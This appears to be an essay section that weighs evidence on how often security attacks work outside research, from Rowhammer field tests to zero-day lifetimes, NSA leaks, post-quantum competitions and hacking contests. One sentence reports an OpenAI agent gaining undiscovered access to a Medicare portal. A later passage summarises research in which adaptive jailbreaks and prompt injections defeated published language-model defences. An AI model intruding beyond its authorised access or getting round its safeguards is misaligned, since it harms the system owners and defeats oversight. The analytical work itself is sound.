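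Laboratory results may not carry over even to machines of the vulnerable type. For *FLIPPYRAM*, Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) gave out thousands of USB sticks containing test software between December 2024 and June 2025, and also offered the software online. Volunteers ran it on their own computers without expert help. The software used five tools to try to work out the memory layout, then up to seven to try to flip bits. The volunteers sent in 1,006 sets of results from 822 machines. Bits flipped in 126 of the sets (12.5%) and on 93 of the machines (11.3%). Laboratory studies had mostly found much higher rates.

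| Year | What researchers tested | Share with bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 129 memory modules on special test equipment | 85% |
| 2015 | 29 laptops | 52% |
| 2020 | 42 DDR4 modules | 31% |
| 2021 | 40 DDR4 modules | 100% |
| 2023 | 33 modules | 18% |
| 2026 | 15 DDR5 devices | 100% |
| 2026 | 822 volunteers' machines, fully automatic | 11% |

These rows measure slightly different things. In a laboratory, researchers know the machine and can adjust the attack until it works, whereas the volunteers' software had to run without that help. The first step was to work out the memory layout, which most of the Rowhammer programs need in order to run, and the tools succeeded in only 453 of the 1,006 sets.

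The choice of tools also affected the results. Bits flipped in 15.8% of the sets from machines with Intel processors but only 1.3% of those from machines with AMD processors, and the researchers had left out the one program known to work well on AMD because it appeared too late. None of the 83 sets from DDR5 machines showed flips, but that reflects the limits of the tools more than the strength of the memory, since Phoenix later succeeded on every DDR5 device in its test pool.

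Heckel and colleagues therefore regard 12.5% as a lower estimate of the share of susceptible machines. Longer runs support this, since the share of machines with flips rose from 4.7% after three hours to 10.6% after eight and 30.7% after sixty. But the sixty-hour runs used the researchers' own computer-room machines, so some of the last increase may come from differences in hardware.

However, 12.5% may overestimate the share of machines an attacker could break into. The researchers stopped once bits flipped and never tried to gain control of the machines. Several of their tools also relied on a memory setting that usually requires special privileges, and an attacker who already has those privileges has less need of Rowhammer. The researchers acknowledge that turning their software into a real attack would take serious engineering. Even so, they consider a share of 10% to 20% large enough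 to interest criminals, and expect that better tools could raise it to between 20% and 40%.

The gap between laboratory and field is to be expected if researchers report the conditions under which their attacks worked. Heckel and colleagues' review of Rowhammer research covered 32 attack papers containing 48 experiments and found recurring weaknesses, including small samples, unrealistic scenarios and attackers with more power than real ones would have. It recommends that researchers separate attacks shown under real-world conditions from theoretical ones. Incentives to overstate the threat probably contribute to these weaknesses, but it is also cheaper to test a few modules on equipment the researchers control.

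Nobody appears to have publicly reported a real-world Rowhammer attack by October 2026. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, a news report on the 2026 GPU attacks, said none had been reported in the wild. Yet Jattke describes Rowhammer, along with Spectre and Meltdown, as a serious concern partly because of its "practical exploitability". Both can be right, since an attack may work on hardware anyone can buy without being worth a criminal's time.

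### Spectre, air gaps and MD5

Meltdown, made public alongside Spectre in January 2018, lets an ordinary program read memory reserved for the operating system. Its discoverers demonstrated it by reading saved passwords. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion thought that Intel took Meltdown seriously because of this demonstration, and that the slow, awkward demonstrations of Rowhammer had worried few people.

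No criminal campaign is publicly known to have depended on either Meltdown or Spectre. The closest case came in 2021, when the researcher Julien Voisin found working Spectre exploits on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. One of them could read the file in which Linux keeps its scrambled passwords. The exploits seem to have come from a commercial toolkit for testing security, and there is no evidence that anyone used them on a victim. One possible reason for the lack of use is that publication prompted software makers to rush out protections in 2018, before attackers had any need to exploit the flaws.

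Covert channels out of air-gapped machines, which have no network connection, are even further from practical use. Researchers have found many, including the hard-drive noises that impressed Ruthenis. In *AIR-FI*, Guri (2020) made a computer's memory emit signals at Wi-Fi frequencies, which a receiver a few metres away could pick up at up to 100 bits a second. At that speed, a one-megabyte document takes about 22 hours to send. The attacker also has to get malicious software onto the isolated machine first, and anyone who can do that with a USB stick can often get the data out the same way.

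*Jumping the Air Gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2021), a study for the security company ESET, examined 17 sets of malicious tools built to attack air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives, and there was no sign that any used sound or radio.

MD5 reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Someone who digitally signs a file signs only the fingerprint, so if two files have the same one (a collision), a signature on either is valid for both, even if one is harmless and the other harmful. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published pairs of inputs that collided. The inputs were meaningless strings, so an engineer could reasonably have doubted that they would harm anyone. By 2007 other researchers could make two files of their own choosing collide by adding specially calculated data to each. In 2008 a team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge the credentials of an organisation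 that vouches for websites, which would have let them impersonate any secure site.

In 2012 investigators discovered Flame, spyware that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread across local networks by posing as a Windows update, with a Microsoft signature that its makers had forged using an MD5 collision. The cryptographer Marc Stevens analysed the forgery and concluded that the makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack, so they had evidently funded their own mathematical research.

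A list of laboratory-only attacks made in 2007 would have included MD5 collisions. An attack called "theoretical" may therefore be one that has not been used yet, and it may stay that way for years. Eight years passed between the first published MD5 collision and the discovery of Flame, malware that used a collision to forge a certificate. Rowhammer has gone twelve years without a known use outside research. But not every attack is later used outside research. Researchers produced the first collision in SHA-1, a stronger hash function related to MD5, in 2017, when browser makers were already abandoning it, and no comparable forgery has come to light.

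This comparison includes these attack classes because they are famous, and Flame because it shows that an attack demonstrated in research can later be used in the real world. Given that selection, one in four or five is not a reliable estimate of how many such attack classes reach real-world use.

### How many published vulnerabilities attackers use

Better figures exist for individual vulnerabilities. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a given published vulnerability in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs et al., 2023) describes the attack records used to build its third version. The records run from July 2016 to the end of 2022 and include attacks on 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%. A 2024 analysis by the Cyentia Institute and FIRST, the organisation that runs EPSS, also put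 the share at around 6%.

The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, which gives a much lower figure. At the end of 2025 the catalogue had just under 1,500 entries, about 0.5% of the more than 300,000 vulnerabilities published by then.

Most of the difference comes from what each source counts as exploitation. The EPSS data come from companies and non-profit groups that run intrusion detectors and decoy machines, which raise an alert when traffic matches the known pattern of an attack. An attempt counts even if it fails. CISA lists a vulnerability only if there is reliable evidence that attackers are actively using it and defenders have something clear to do, such as installing an update. The alerts miss attacks for which nobody has written a pattern, and both methods miss attacks that nobody notices.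 Rowhammer would be unusually easy to miss because its damage looks like faulty memory.

Most published vulnerabilities have no known use, whichever figure one prefers, so the lack of known Rowhammer use is less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose someone gives even odds that Rowhammer is unworkable outside the laboratory. Nobody will use it if it is unworkable, but even if it works, there is a 94% chance that nobody will be seen using it, assuming it is no more likely to be used than the average published vulnerability. Seeing no use therefore raises the probability that it is unworkable only from 50% to about 52%. Rowhammer is far better known than the average vulnerability, and researchers have published working code. If a workable Rowhammer attack therefore had a 30% chance of observed use, seeing none would still be weak evidence, raising the probability that it is unworkable to 59%.

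The comparison is limited because the figures count single vulnerabilities, while Rowhammer is an attack class. Most individual buffer overflows also go unused, but attackers have used the class for decades. A class with no known use after twelve years is stronger evidence of a practical obstacle than a single unused vulnerability. The figures also cannot show whether that obstacle is technical or economic.

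### Too difficult, or just not worth it

One explanation for why attackers don't use Rowhammer is that it fails outside the laboratory, because real targets rarely meet all the conditions at once. The other is that it works well enough, but attackers have easier ways in. Anonymousaisafety gives both explanations in a comment, listing the conditions and pointing out that while researchers keep publishing hardware attacks, attackers still leave infected USB drives lying around and let people download malicious software themselves.

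*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2022) develops the economic explanation into a mathematical theory. Building a working exploit takes a lot of work up front, however many machines it is used on. An attacker who already has an exploit that works on many machines gains little from a second one for the same software, and does better to wait until updates have made the first one useless. The model predicts that attackers who target large numbers of machines will mostly use only one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer vulnerabilities that are simple to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. The researchers found that these predictions matched data on about two million attack signatures.

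Recent attacks on phones follow this pattern. Hackaday describes malicious software that McAfee found in more than 50 apps in Google's official Android store. It carried 22 exploits, all for vulnerabilities that Google had fixed by May 2021, so its makers could take over old phones in 2026 without discovering anything new. The same article says there are "certainly easier ways" than the GPU attacks to run hostile code on a home computer.

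This evidence fits the second explanation without ruling out the first. Attackers would use old Android exploits whether Rowhammer was useless to them or just difficult to use. Telling the explanations apart requires asking whether attackers would turn to Rowhammer if the easier attacks stopped working.

If Rowhammer fails outside the laboratory, attackers who lost their other options would still not use it. They would bribe an employee, steal the machine or give up. If it is merely expensive, its use should begin once every alternative costs more. A fall in its own cost should have the same effect, and costs may be falling, since the FLIPPYRAM researchers have published their automated software. (An AI might face very different costs from a human attacker.)

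Air gaps and the Flame malware are rough historical tests of what attackers do when an easy route is blocked. Disconnecting a computer from every network removes the easiest way to attack it. The attackers whom Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz studied then used USB drives, the next easiest method, rather than the exotic channels that researchers have demonstrated. Flame's makers needed a signature that would make victims' computers accept their program as a genuine Windows update. They used new cryptography to forge one, which was presumably easier than stealing Microsoft's signing keys.

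Both cases suggest that attackers start with the methods that take the fewest resources. A demonstrated attack may therefore go unused for a long time, until a valuable target is immune to all the easier methods. This applies only to attacks that can work on the target in question. Rowhammer cannot work on a machine that runs no outside code, makes decisions by a vote among three computers and drops unexpected traffic, whatever resources the attacker has. It probably can work on a shared cloud server, though attackers would have easier methods to try first.

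Rowhammer can be counted in two ways in the historical record. It counts as zero in a tally of attacks on real victims. In a tally of what a capable attacker could do to a shared server if easier methods were unavailable, it counts as a partial success, because researchers have repeatedly taken control of real machines, though usually machines they knew well. People who cite Rowhammer as proof that nothing is secure assume that these results extend to every kind of machine. People who dismiss it for lack of victims treat the record of actual attacks as a measure of what is possible.

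### Fixing crashes that nobody has exploited

Software makers often have to act before they know whether an attack will become practical. In a LessWrong discussion of the norm "POC or GTFO", one participant argued that in real security thinking, nobody has grounds to believe in a vulnerability until someone has demonstrated it. Another replied with a notice from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla's developers had no exploit, but they had fixed several crashes that showed signs of memory corruption and presumed that "with enough effort at least some of these could be exploited". According to the participant who cited the notice, they treated the crashes as security vulnerabilities, gave the fix high priority and kept the details private until it was ready.

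A further reply defended Mozilla. It argued that developers can make that presumption about a new crash without a demonstration, because the security community has already turned tens of thousands of very similar faults into serious attacks. But it claimed that researchers who worry about misaligned AI have no comparable history to draw on and do not agree among themselves about what the real problems are.

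The "tens of thousands" figure comes from a commenter and counts only successes, not the similar crashes that turned out to be harmless. Mozilla doesn't need to know precisely what share of crashes can be exploited. Fixing a crash usually takes little work, and developers want to remove crashes anyway, so even a small chance of an exploit justifies the fix. Only a much more reliable estimate would justify replacing all the memory in a data centre because of Rowhammer.

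Another comment in the discussion raised a harder case for the norm. By 2006 cryptographers were holding a conference on codes that could resist quantum computers, although the best demonstration of the threat was a machine that had factored 15. They had no history of similar attacks, but they had a mathematical proof that a large enough quantum computer would break the codes then in use. The remaining doubt was whether anyone could build one.

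## Successful attacks that stayed secret

The lack of any known Rowhammer victim would be weaker evidence that no such attacks have happened if the attackers most able to use Rowhammer were also the least likely to reveal it. A criminal who encrypts a hospital's files has to announce the break-in to collect a ransom, but a spy who reads a foreign ministry's mail has reason to keep it secret, since the spy may lose access as soon as the ministry finds out.

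Intelligence agencies hide their failures as well as their successes, so secrecy alone doesn't bias the record in defenders' favour. The direction of the bias depends on what defenders notice. A failed attack may crash a program or trigger an alarm, which the defender can report, while a skilful intrusion may leave nothing that anyone recognises. Suppose, using invented rates, that 30% of attempts succeed, and that 2% of the successes and 10% of the failures become public. Out of 1,000 attempts, the public would hear of 6 successes and 70 failures, so successes would make up only about 8% of the record. Several historical cases show how long a success can stay hidden.

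### Secrets that lasted for years

| Secret | Known or used since | Public since | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of Enigma | 1932 (Poland), 1940 (Britain) | 1974 | 34 to 42 years |
| Rigged Crypto AG machines | 1970 | 2020 | 50 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | at least 16 years |
| EternalBlue | 2012 or earlier | 2017 | at least 5 years |

Enigma was the cipher machine of the German armed forces. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out its wiring in December 1932, and from 1940 British codebreakers at Bletchley Park regularly read German air force messages. German officers investigated leaks more than once and concluded that the machine was secure. Most of the public did not learn that Enigma had been broken until 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, a former British intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. The secrecy had also hidden a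 serious failure at Bletchley, which could not read Atlantic U-boat messages for about ten months after the German navy added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' machines in February 1942.

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, though never to the Soviet Union or China. In February 2020 the Washington Post and two European broadcasters revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and had it sell machines whose messages they could decrypt. According to the documents behind the story, about 40% of the foreign government messages that US codebreakers decoded in the 1980s came from these machines.

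Differential cryptanalysis is the only new attack class among the four. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and works out the key from how the differences spread through the cipher. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990 and found that DES, the US encryption standard of the 1970s, resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, explained that his team had known the technique by 1974 and had strengthened DES against it. They kept it secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, which also knew it. Other designers didn't know to protect against the technique, and it worked against several later ciphers, including Japan's FEAL. A cryptographer in 1985 who thought the published list of attack classes was complete would have been wrong.

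EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. The Washington Post reported that the agency had used it for more than five years. The NSA warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen it, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry malware used it to infect more than 200,000 computers.

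The gaps in the table are not representative of secret attacks. People remember these cases because the secrets were important and lasted a long time, which makes the average gap look too long. But attacks that are still secret cannot appear in the table, which makes the average look too short.

### Looking for old attacks in download records

Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for hidden attacks more systematically in *Before We Knew It*. The antivirus company Symantec kept records of the programs customers had downloaded on 11 million Windows computers, including programs that nobody yet recognised as malicious. Once a vulnerability became public and Symantec could identify files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras searched the old records for those files. If a computer had downloaded one before the vulnerability became public, they counted this as a zero-day attack.

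They found such attacks on 18 vulnerabilities that became public between 2008 and 2011. The attacks went on for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. The researchers describe these durations as lower bounds. The first trace of the longest attack dates from February 2008, the month the download records began, so that attack may have started earlier. Public databases dated the first exploit in only four of the 18 cases. Each date was within a day of disclosure, although those attacks had started at least eight months earlier.

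Analysts had already recognised only seven of the 18 as zero-days, or 39%. That is one of the few available measurements of how often hidden attacks enter the record. If analysts had recognised the same share of all zero-days in those years, the 31 that Symantec had reported would imply a true total of about 80. (The paper gives the figure of 31, but its yearly counts add up to 43, which would imply about 110.)

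The estimate is rough, and the true total could well be higher. The method missed 24 zero-days that Symantec had already reported, mainly because it could not detect attacks through websites, attacks hidden in documents, or malware that changes its own file with every copy. It also could not find attacks on vulnerabilities that were still secret when the study ended. It measured attacks, not break-ins, since a downloaded file may never have run.

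The study suggests why zero-day attacks are easy to miss. For 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities, zero-day attacks hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, when other attackers could use the same vulnerability, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Most of the activity that defenders see therefore comes from attackers who start after disclosure.

### A private stock of exploits

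Download records can reveal an attack only after someone has recognised the vulnerability. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of RAND, a US research organisation, studied exploits that their owners were still keeping secret. They got the data from an anonymous group they call BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and excluded another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive.

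By March 2016, the vulnerabilities behind about 40% of these exploits were public and those behind 38% were still secret. For the rest, either programmers had removed the flaw from newer versions without realising it was a security problem, or BUSBY was still checking.

Ablon and Bogart estimated how long exploits last from a sample of 127, using a method from medical research for studies that end while some patients are still alive. The method includes the years that still-secret exploits had survived so far, because counting only those that had become public would underestimate lifetimes. Half of the exploits lasted at least 5.1 years after BUSBY found the vulnerability. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The mean of 6.9 years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8) is less certain, because so many exploits were still secret that the researchers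 had to extend the survival curve with a mathematical model.

In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in the stock, but over the full 14 years they found and disclosed 40%. A median lifetime of about five years would imply a faster loss, around 13% a year at a steady rate. The lifetime calculation left out 80 exploits, including those for software that nobody maintained, which probably explains part of the difference.

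Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap is small either because vulnerabilities are so plentiful that two searchers seldom pick the same one, or because they are so hard to find that few searchers reach them. Either way, a better searcher would have plenty left to find. They also looked for features that might predict how long a vulnerability lasts, such as its type and the operating system, and found no clear pattern, although their sample may have been too small to show one. The Intercept (2017) reported that severe vulnerabilities were no more likely than minor ones to be fixed quickly.

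These results give governments a reason to keep vulnerabilities secret. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell software makers about the ones its agencies have found. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if exploits last long enough and rediscovery is rare enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to share the vulnerabilities the NSA has.

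But an exploit can stay secret without ever being used in a break-in. Exploit developers generally don't learn how customers use their work, or whether they use it at all. One team told Ablon and Bogart that 99% of its exploits went to customers, while another put its share closer to 50%. The study also compared a private stock only with what became public, so it could not show how often two secret groups hold the same exploit, which the researchers had wanted to know.

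### What annual counts leave out

Google's threat intelligence group counts vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a fix was available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reported 90 for 2025, 78 for 2024 and a record 100 for 2023. The group's earlier totals were 75 for 2024 and 98 for 2023 (ThaiCERT, *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024*, 2025), so later discoveries have added only three to the 2024 count and two to the 2023 count.

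Such small corrections don't mean that few attacks stay hidden. Google assigns each zero-day to the year the vulnerability became public. If attackers have been using one since 2021 and nobody has noticed, it doesn't count towards any year yet.

Charrier and colleagues warn that their figures include only detected and disclosed zero-days. In 2025, fourteen of these affected edge devices, such as routers and security appliances, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. The researchers think this is an undercount, because most of these devices lack the intrusion-detection software used on ordinary computers. Browsers made up less than 10% of the total, a historic low. The researchers take this as a sign that browser defences are working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding, and the count doesn't show how much each contributed. The count can also overstate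 the number of attacks, since several discovered in 2025 used three or more vulnerabilities at once.

How soon defenders discover an attack can depend on what the attacker wants. Criminals were exploiting flaws in Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, and there was suspicious activity as early as 10 July. Google's team began tracking the campaign in late September, when the attackers sent executives many emails claiming to have stolen their companies' data, a step that a spy with the same exploits would not have taken.

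In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and this was discovered only later. Intrusions can evidently go undiscovered for a while even when the intruder is not a spy agency.

### Whether secrecy rescues the frequency claim

Someone who expects a superhuman attacker to break into almost anything can use this evidence to answer the selection objection. If the record leaves out the best attackers' successes, a low rate of known success is weak evidence that systems are safe. This reply is fair, but it only removes an argument against the frequency claim. Supporting the claim would require some idea of how many hidden successes there were and how many attempts they took, because secrecy is compatible with any number.

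Ablon and Bogart nearly make the frequency claim. They write that any serious attacker "can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target", although they once say "likely" instead of "always". They interviewed people who develop and sell exploits, so the remark deserves some weight. But their data cannot confirm it, because the 207 entries are exploits that BUSBY had obtained. Testing it would require a list of the targets that customers asked for, including those for which the group found nothing.

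A dependable supply of exploits costs much more than a single exploit. In a later report, RAND estimated that one programme would need about $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long the underlying vulnerabilities will last.

Leaks provide a partial check, because an agency's internal documents may describe what it cannot do. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of such documents, many of which describe ways around encryption. The NSA spent about $250 million a year on a project to influence the design of commercial products, partly in secret, so that it could exploit them. It also collected companies' encryption keys and, with its British counterpart, tapped the private links among Google's data centres and among Yahoo's, which carried data unencrypted.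 The documents also strengthened suspicions about an official random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. Researchers had warned in 2007 that whoever chose its constants might be able to predict its output.

Some of the documents record failures. Tor is a network that hides who is communicating with whom, and according to one presentation, the agency would never be able to identify all Tor users all the time. In December 2014 Der Spiegel published files in which the NSA rated the problems that different tools caused it from "trivial" to "catastrophic". It rated Tor and the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt "major" and some combinations of tools "catastrophic". In one case from 2012, analysts could not read intercepted messages that had been encrypted with the email program PGP.

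The NSA does seem to have broken some encryption directly. The leaked files describe large-scale decryption of traffic from virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted connections into private networks. In 2015 David Adrian and colleagues proposed an explanation. Many servers relied on the same 1,024-bit prime number when agreeing on a key. A government could afford to do one enormous calculation on that prime and then decrypt each connection with little extra computation. They estimated that one such calculation would expose about two-thirds of VPN servers. They could not prove that the NSA had done it, and servers could avoid the attack by using larger primes.

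The Shadow Brokers released their first batch of working tools in August 2016. It included exploits for Cisco and Fortinet firewalls, in files about three years old. Cisco had not known about one of the flaws. That flaw and the one behind EternalBlue were both buffer overflows, one of the oldest attack classes, and none of the published tools seems to have introduced a new class on the scale of Rowhammer or Spectre. At least in this collection, the NSA's advantage came from finding unknown flaws in familiar classes.

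Leaks also have selection effects. The details of the NSA's best codebreaking were probably in files that Snowden could not open, and anything the agency has learned since 2013 is missing from his collection. Newspapers published only part of what he took, and a successful attack is usually bigger news than a failed one, so the failures they did report are more informative. The Shadow Brokers' collection doesn't show which attacks failed, because nobody keeps an exploit in a toolkit if it never worked.

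Within those limits, the leaks support a higher estimate of attackers' success against some targets than others. A well-funded agency could often get into organisations that relied on ordinary software and network equipment, and the public record before 2013 understated this. There is no comparable evidence that it could break strong, correctly used encryption, although it could often steal the message before encryption or after decryption. Even if such an agency is a good stand-in for a superhuman attacker, its leaked files don't provide a base rate of success. The Washington Post reported from a leaked budget that the NSA expected to control at least 85,000 implants (hidden software or hardware in other people's machines) by the end of 2013, up from 21,252 in 2008. The report did not include how many machines the agency had tried and failed to enter.

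## Records that count failures as well as breaks

For some groups of systems, failed attacks are public as well as breaks, because someone listed the targets before the attacks began and then tracked what happened to each one. The failed attacks on machines the NSA tried to enter are not public.

Such a list removes the distortion that makes breaks look more common than they are. If every system stays on the list whatever happens to it, *r* and *q* in the earlier formula (the chances that a break and a successful defence are recorded) are both 1, so the recorded share of breaks is *k*/*N*, the true base rate. Medical journals similarly ask researchers to register trials in advance, so that trials that find nothing still appear on the register.

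A break rate calculated from these records can still mislead, because it counts a system as unbroken even if nobody seriously attacked it or if it will be broken next year. The rate also depends on how systems were chosen for the list. A list of locks that burglars volunteered to pick would give a very different rate from a list of every lock on a street, even if both were complete.

### Candidates for post-quantum encryption

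In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose encryption and digital signature methods that could withstand a large quantum computer. It received 82 submissions by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 as complete. Anyone could enter, NIST published every design, and the teams had a strong motive to find flaws in each other's work.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer on several of the competing teams, counted the submissions that had failed. He counted a submission as failed if known attacks brought the smallest version its designers proposed below NIST's minimum strength. That minimum was roughly the work of finding a key for AES-128, a widely used cipher, by trying every possibility.

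| Group | Broken by 2023 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 33 of 69 | 48% |
| Those still unbroken when the first round ended | 12 of 48 | 25% |
| Those NIST selected for the second round | 10 of 28 | 36% |

The weakest designs fell early. Attackers broke 21 of the 69 (30%) in the first round, which lasted about 13 months. Over nearly five more years, they broke 12 of the remaining 48, or about 6% a year. A break rate measured soon after publication would therefore be a poor guide for designs that have already survived years of attack.

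The third row is odder, because the submissions that NIST's experts selected did worse than the unbroken ones in general. One possible reason is that cryptographers spent more time attacking designs that might become standards. Another is that NIST also wanted speed and small keys, which tend to reduce the margin of safety. But the difference is small in absolute terms. At a rate of 25%, seven of the 28 would have failed instead of ten.

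SIKE is the competition's best-known failure. It used isogenies, a kind of map between elliptic curves. Two people start from the same curve, and each applies a secret map and publishes the resulting curve. Working out a secret map from the two curves alone still appears to be very hard. But to agree on a shared key, they also had to publish where their maps sent certain agreed points. On 30 July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to use those points to recover a secret map. Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, without a quantum computer.

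NIST had advanced SIKE to a fourth round 25 days before the attack appeared. The scheme behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and the attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Experts had therefore missed, for eleven years, an attack whose main ingredient was already published. This strongly supports the existence claim.

SIKE also belongs to a known set of designs, unlike Rowhammer or Spectre, so we can calculate what share of the set was broken. It was one of 15 candidates that NIST kept for the third round in July 2020. By the end of July 2022, attacks that ran on ordinary computers had defeated two of them, SIKE and Rainbow. Ward Beullens broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a signature scheme, in a weekend on a laptop. That is about 13% of the candidates in two years, and all 15 had already survived two rounds of elimination.

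More recent attacks have been less severe. NIST began a separate competition for signatures in 2023, with 40 candidates. In 2025 Lars Ran published an attack on UOV, one of the leading candidates, that reduced its estimated strength by between 4 and 20 bits depending on the version. Each bit lost halves the attacker's work, so losing 20 bits cuts it by a factor of about a million, but the attack still required far too much computation to carry out.

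Many of Bernstein's 33 failures are similarly far from practical attacks. An attack that takes 2¹¹⁰ steps falls below NIST's minimum, though no existing computer could finish it. Borderline cases also depend on disputed estimates. Bernstein accuses NIST of overstating the strength of Kyber-512, the smallest version of the encryption method it chose, by multiplying numbers that it should have added.

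*On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022) draws a more favourable lesson from the same competition. It acknowledges that arguments over the winning designs involved personal animosity and accusations of motivated reasoning, but treats the process as an excellent example of how researchers should handle uncertain assumptions, partly because of flawed entries like SIKE and Rainbow. It also describes the length and depth of the scrutiny as rare even in cryptography. If so, "unbroken" means more here than in most records, because skilled people tried to break the designs.

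On either view, 48% is not a base rate for encryption in general. The competition asked for new designs, many of them based on mathematics that few people had studied, while AES had already survived about two decades of public attack. For the 69 designs themselves, 48% is the minimum share that are weak. Bernstein warns that the true share could be much higher, since an attack may be secret or still undiscovered.

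### Published defences for AI models

Researchers usually publish defences for machine-learning models with test results, and other researchers then try to defeat those defences. Much of the early work concerned adversarial examples, such as a photograph of a cat with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a model mistake it for a truck.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker who knew everything about the model, and none came with a mathematical guarantee. An attacker normally creates an adversarial example by computing the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. Seven of the nine defences worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding a processing step that has no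 gradient. Athalye and colleagues replaced that step with a smooth approximation so that they could compute a usable gradient. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly before the conference took place.

The conference had made the list of defences, so the attackers could not leave one out for being too hard to break. Two of the nine held, and both trained the model on adversarial examples instead of trying to hide the gradient.

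In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues attacked another 13 defences and defeated all of them. The designers had tried to test these defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built for the particular defence, but had tested them poorly. This time the attackers chose the targets themselves, to illustrate a variety of approaches.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied the same method to language models. It tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document or web page that the model reads). The attackers adapted their prompts to each defence, using methods that included automated search and human effort. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

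The 90% is a share of attempts against one defence, while 12 out of 12 is a share of defences. An attacker who gets through once in ten attempts has still broken a defence that was supposed to stop every attempt, so the share of defences broken can be very high even when the share of successful attempts is low.

If the 13 defences of 2020 had been a random sample, breaking all 13 would be strong evidence of a high break rate, since a true rate of 80% would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). But suppose a team studies 20 defences, breaks 13 and writes about only those. Its published break rate would be 100%, although it broke only 65% of the defences it studied. Nothing suggests that either team did this, but their published results would look the same if they had.

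Carlini is also an author of all three papers. The rates therefore show what a few of the field's best attackers can do to academic prototypes, many of which were never deployed. The rates are probably too high for the defences companies use, which attackers can rarely study so closely.

The original near-zero figures point to the opposite bias. Before the adaptive attacks, anyone counting successes and failures would have recorded most of these defences as having held, though they had held only against weak attackers. The same could be true of any system with a good record, unless there is evidence of how hard people tried to break it.

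### Hacking contests

Pwn2Own is a series of contests run by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to manufacturers. The organisers announce a list of products and a prize for each. Contestants register for the products they want to attack, then have a limited time on stage to make their exploits work against a fully updated version.

*Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) and Childs's reports on the second and third days list the result of every entry in the May contest. Those results give the following totals.

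| Result | Entries |
|---|---|
| Worked, using only new vulnerabilities | 26 |
| Worked, using both new and known vulnerabilities | 3 |
| Worked, but the organisers recorded only a collision with known work | 7 |
| Failed in the time allowed | 8 |
| Withdrawn | 5 |
| Total | 49 |

Attackers succeeded in 36 of the 44 entries that went ahead, or 82%. Counting the withdrawals as failures reduces the rate to 73%, and counting only the 26 successes with entirely new vulnerabilities reduces it further to 53%. The right rate depends on the purpose. A real intruder would use a vulnerability that the manufacturer knows about but has not fixed, so successes with known vulnerabilities belong in an estimate of danger, but not in an estimate of how often a search for new vulnerabilities succeeds.

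The same entries covered 19 products. Contestants broke 16 of them, all except Firefox, Safari and an Oracle database. For both Microsoft SharePoint and VMware ESXi, one team failed and another succeeded, so a failed entry is weak evidence that a product is secure.

Web browsers resisted attack much better than the other targets. One of the six entries against browsers worked, on Microsoft Edge, compared with 35 of the other 43 entries. But the requirements varied. The entries against Windows 11 and Red Hat Linux started with an ordinary user's access to the machine and had to gain greater control of it, which is much easier than breaking in from outside.

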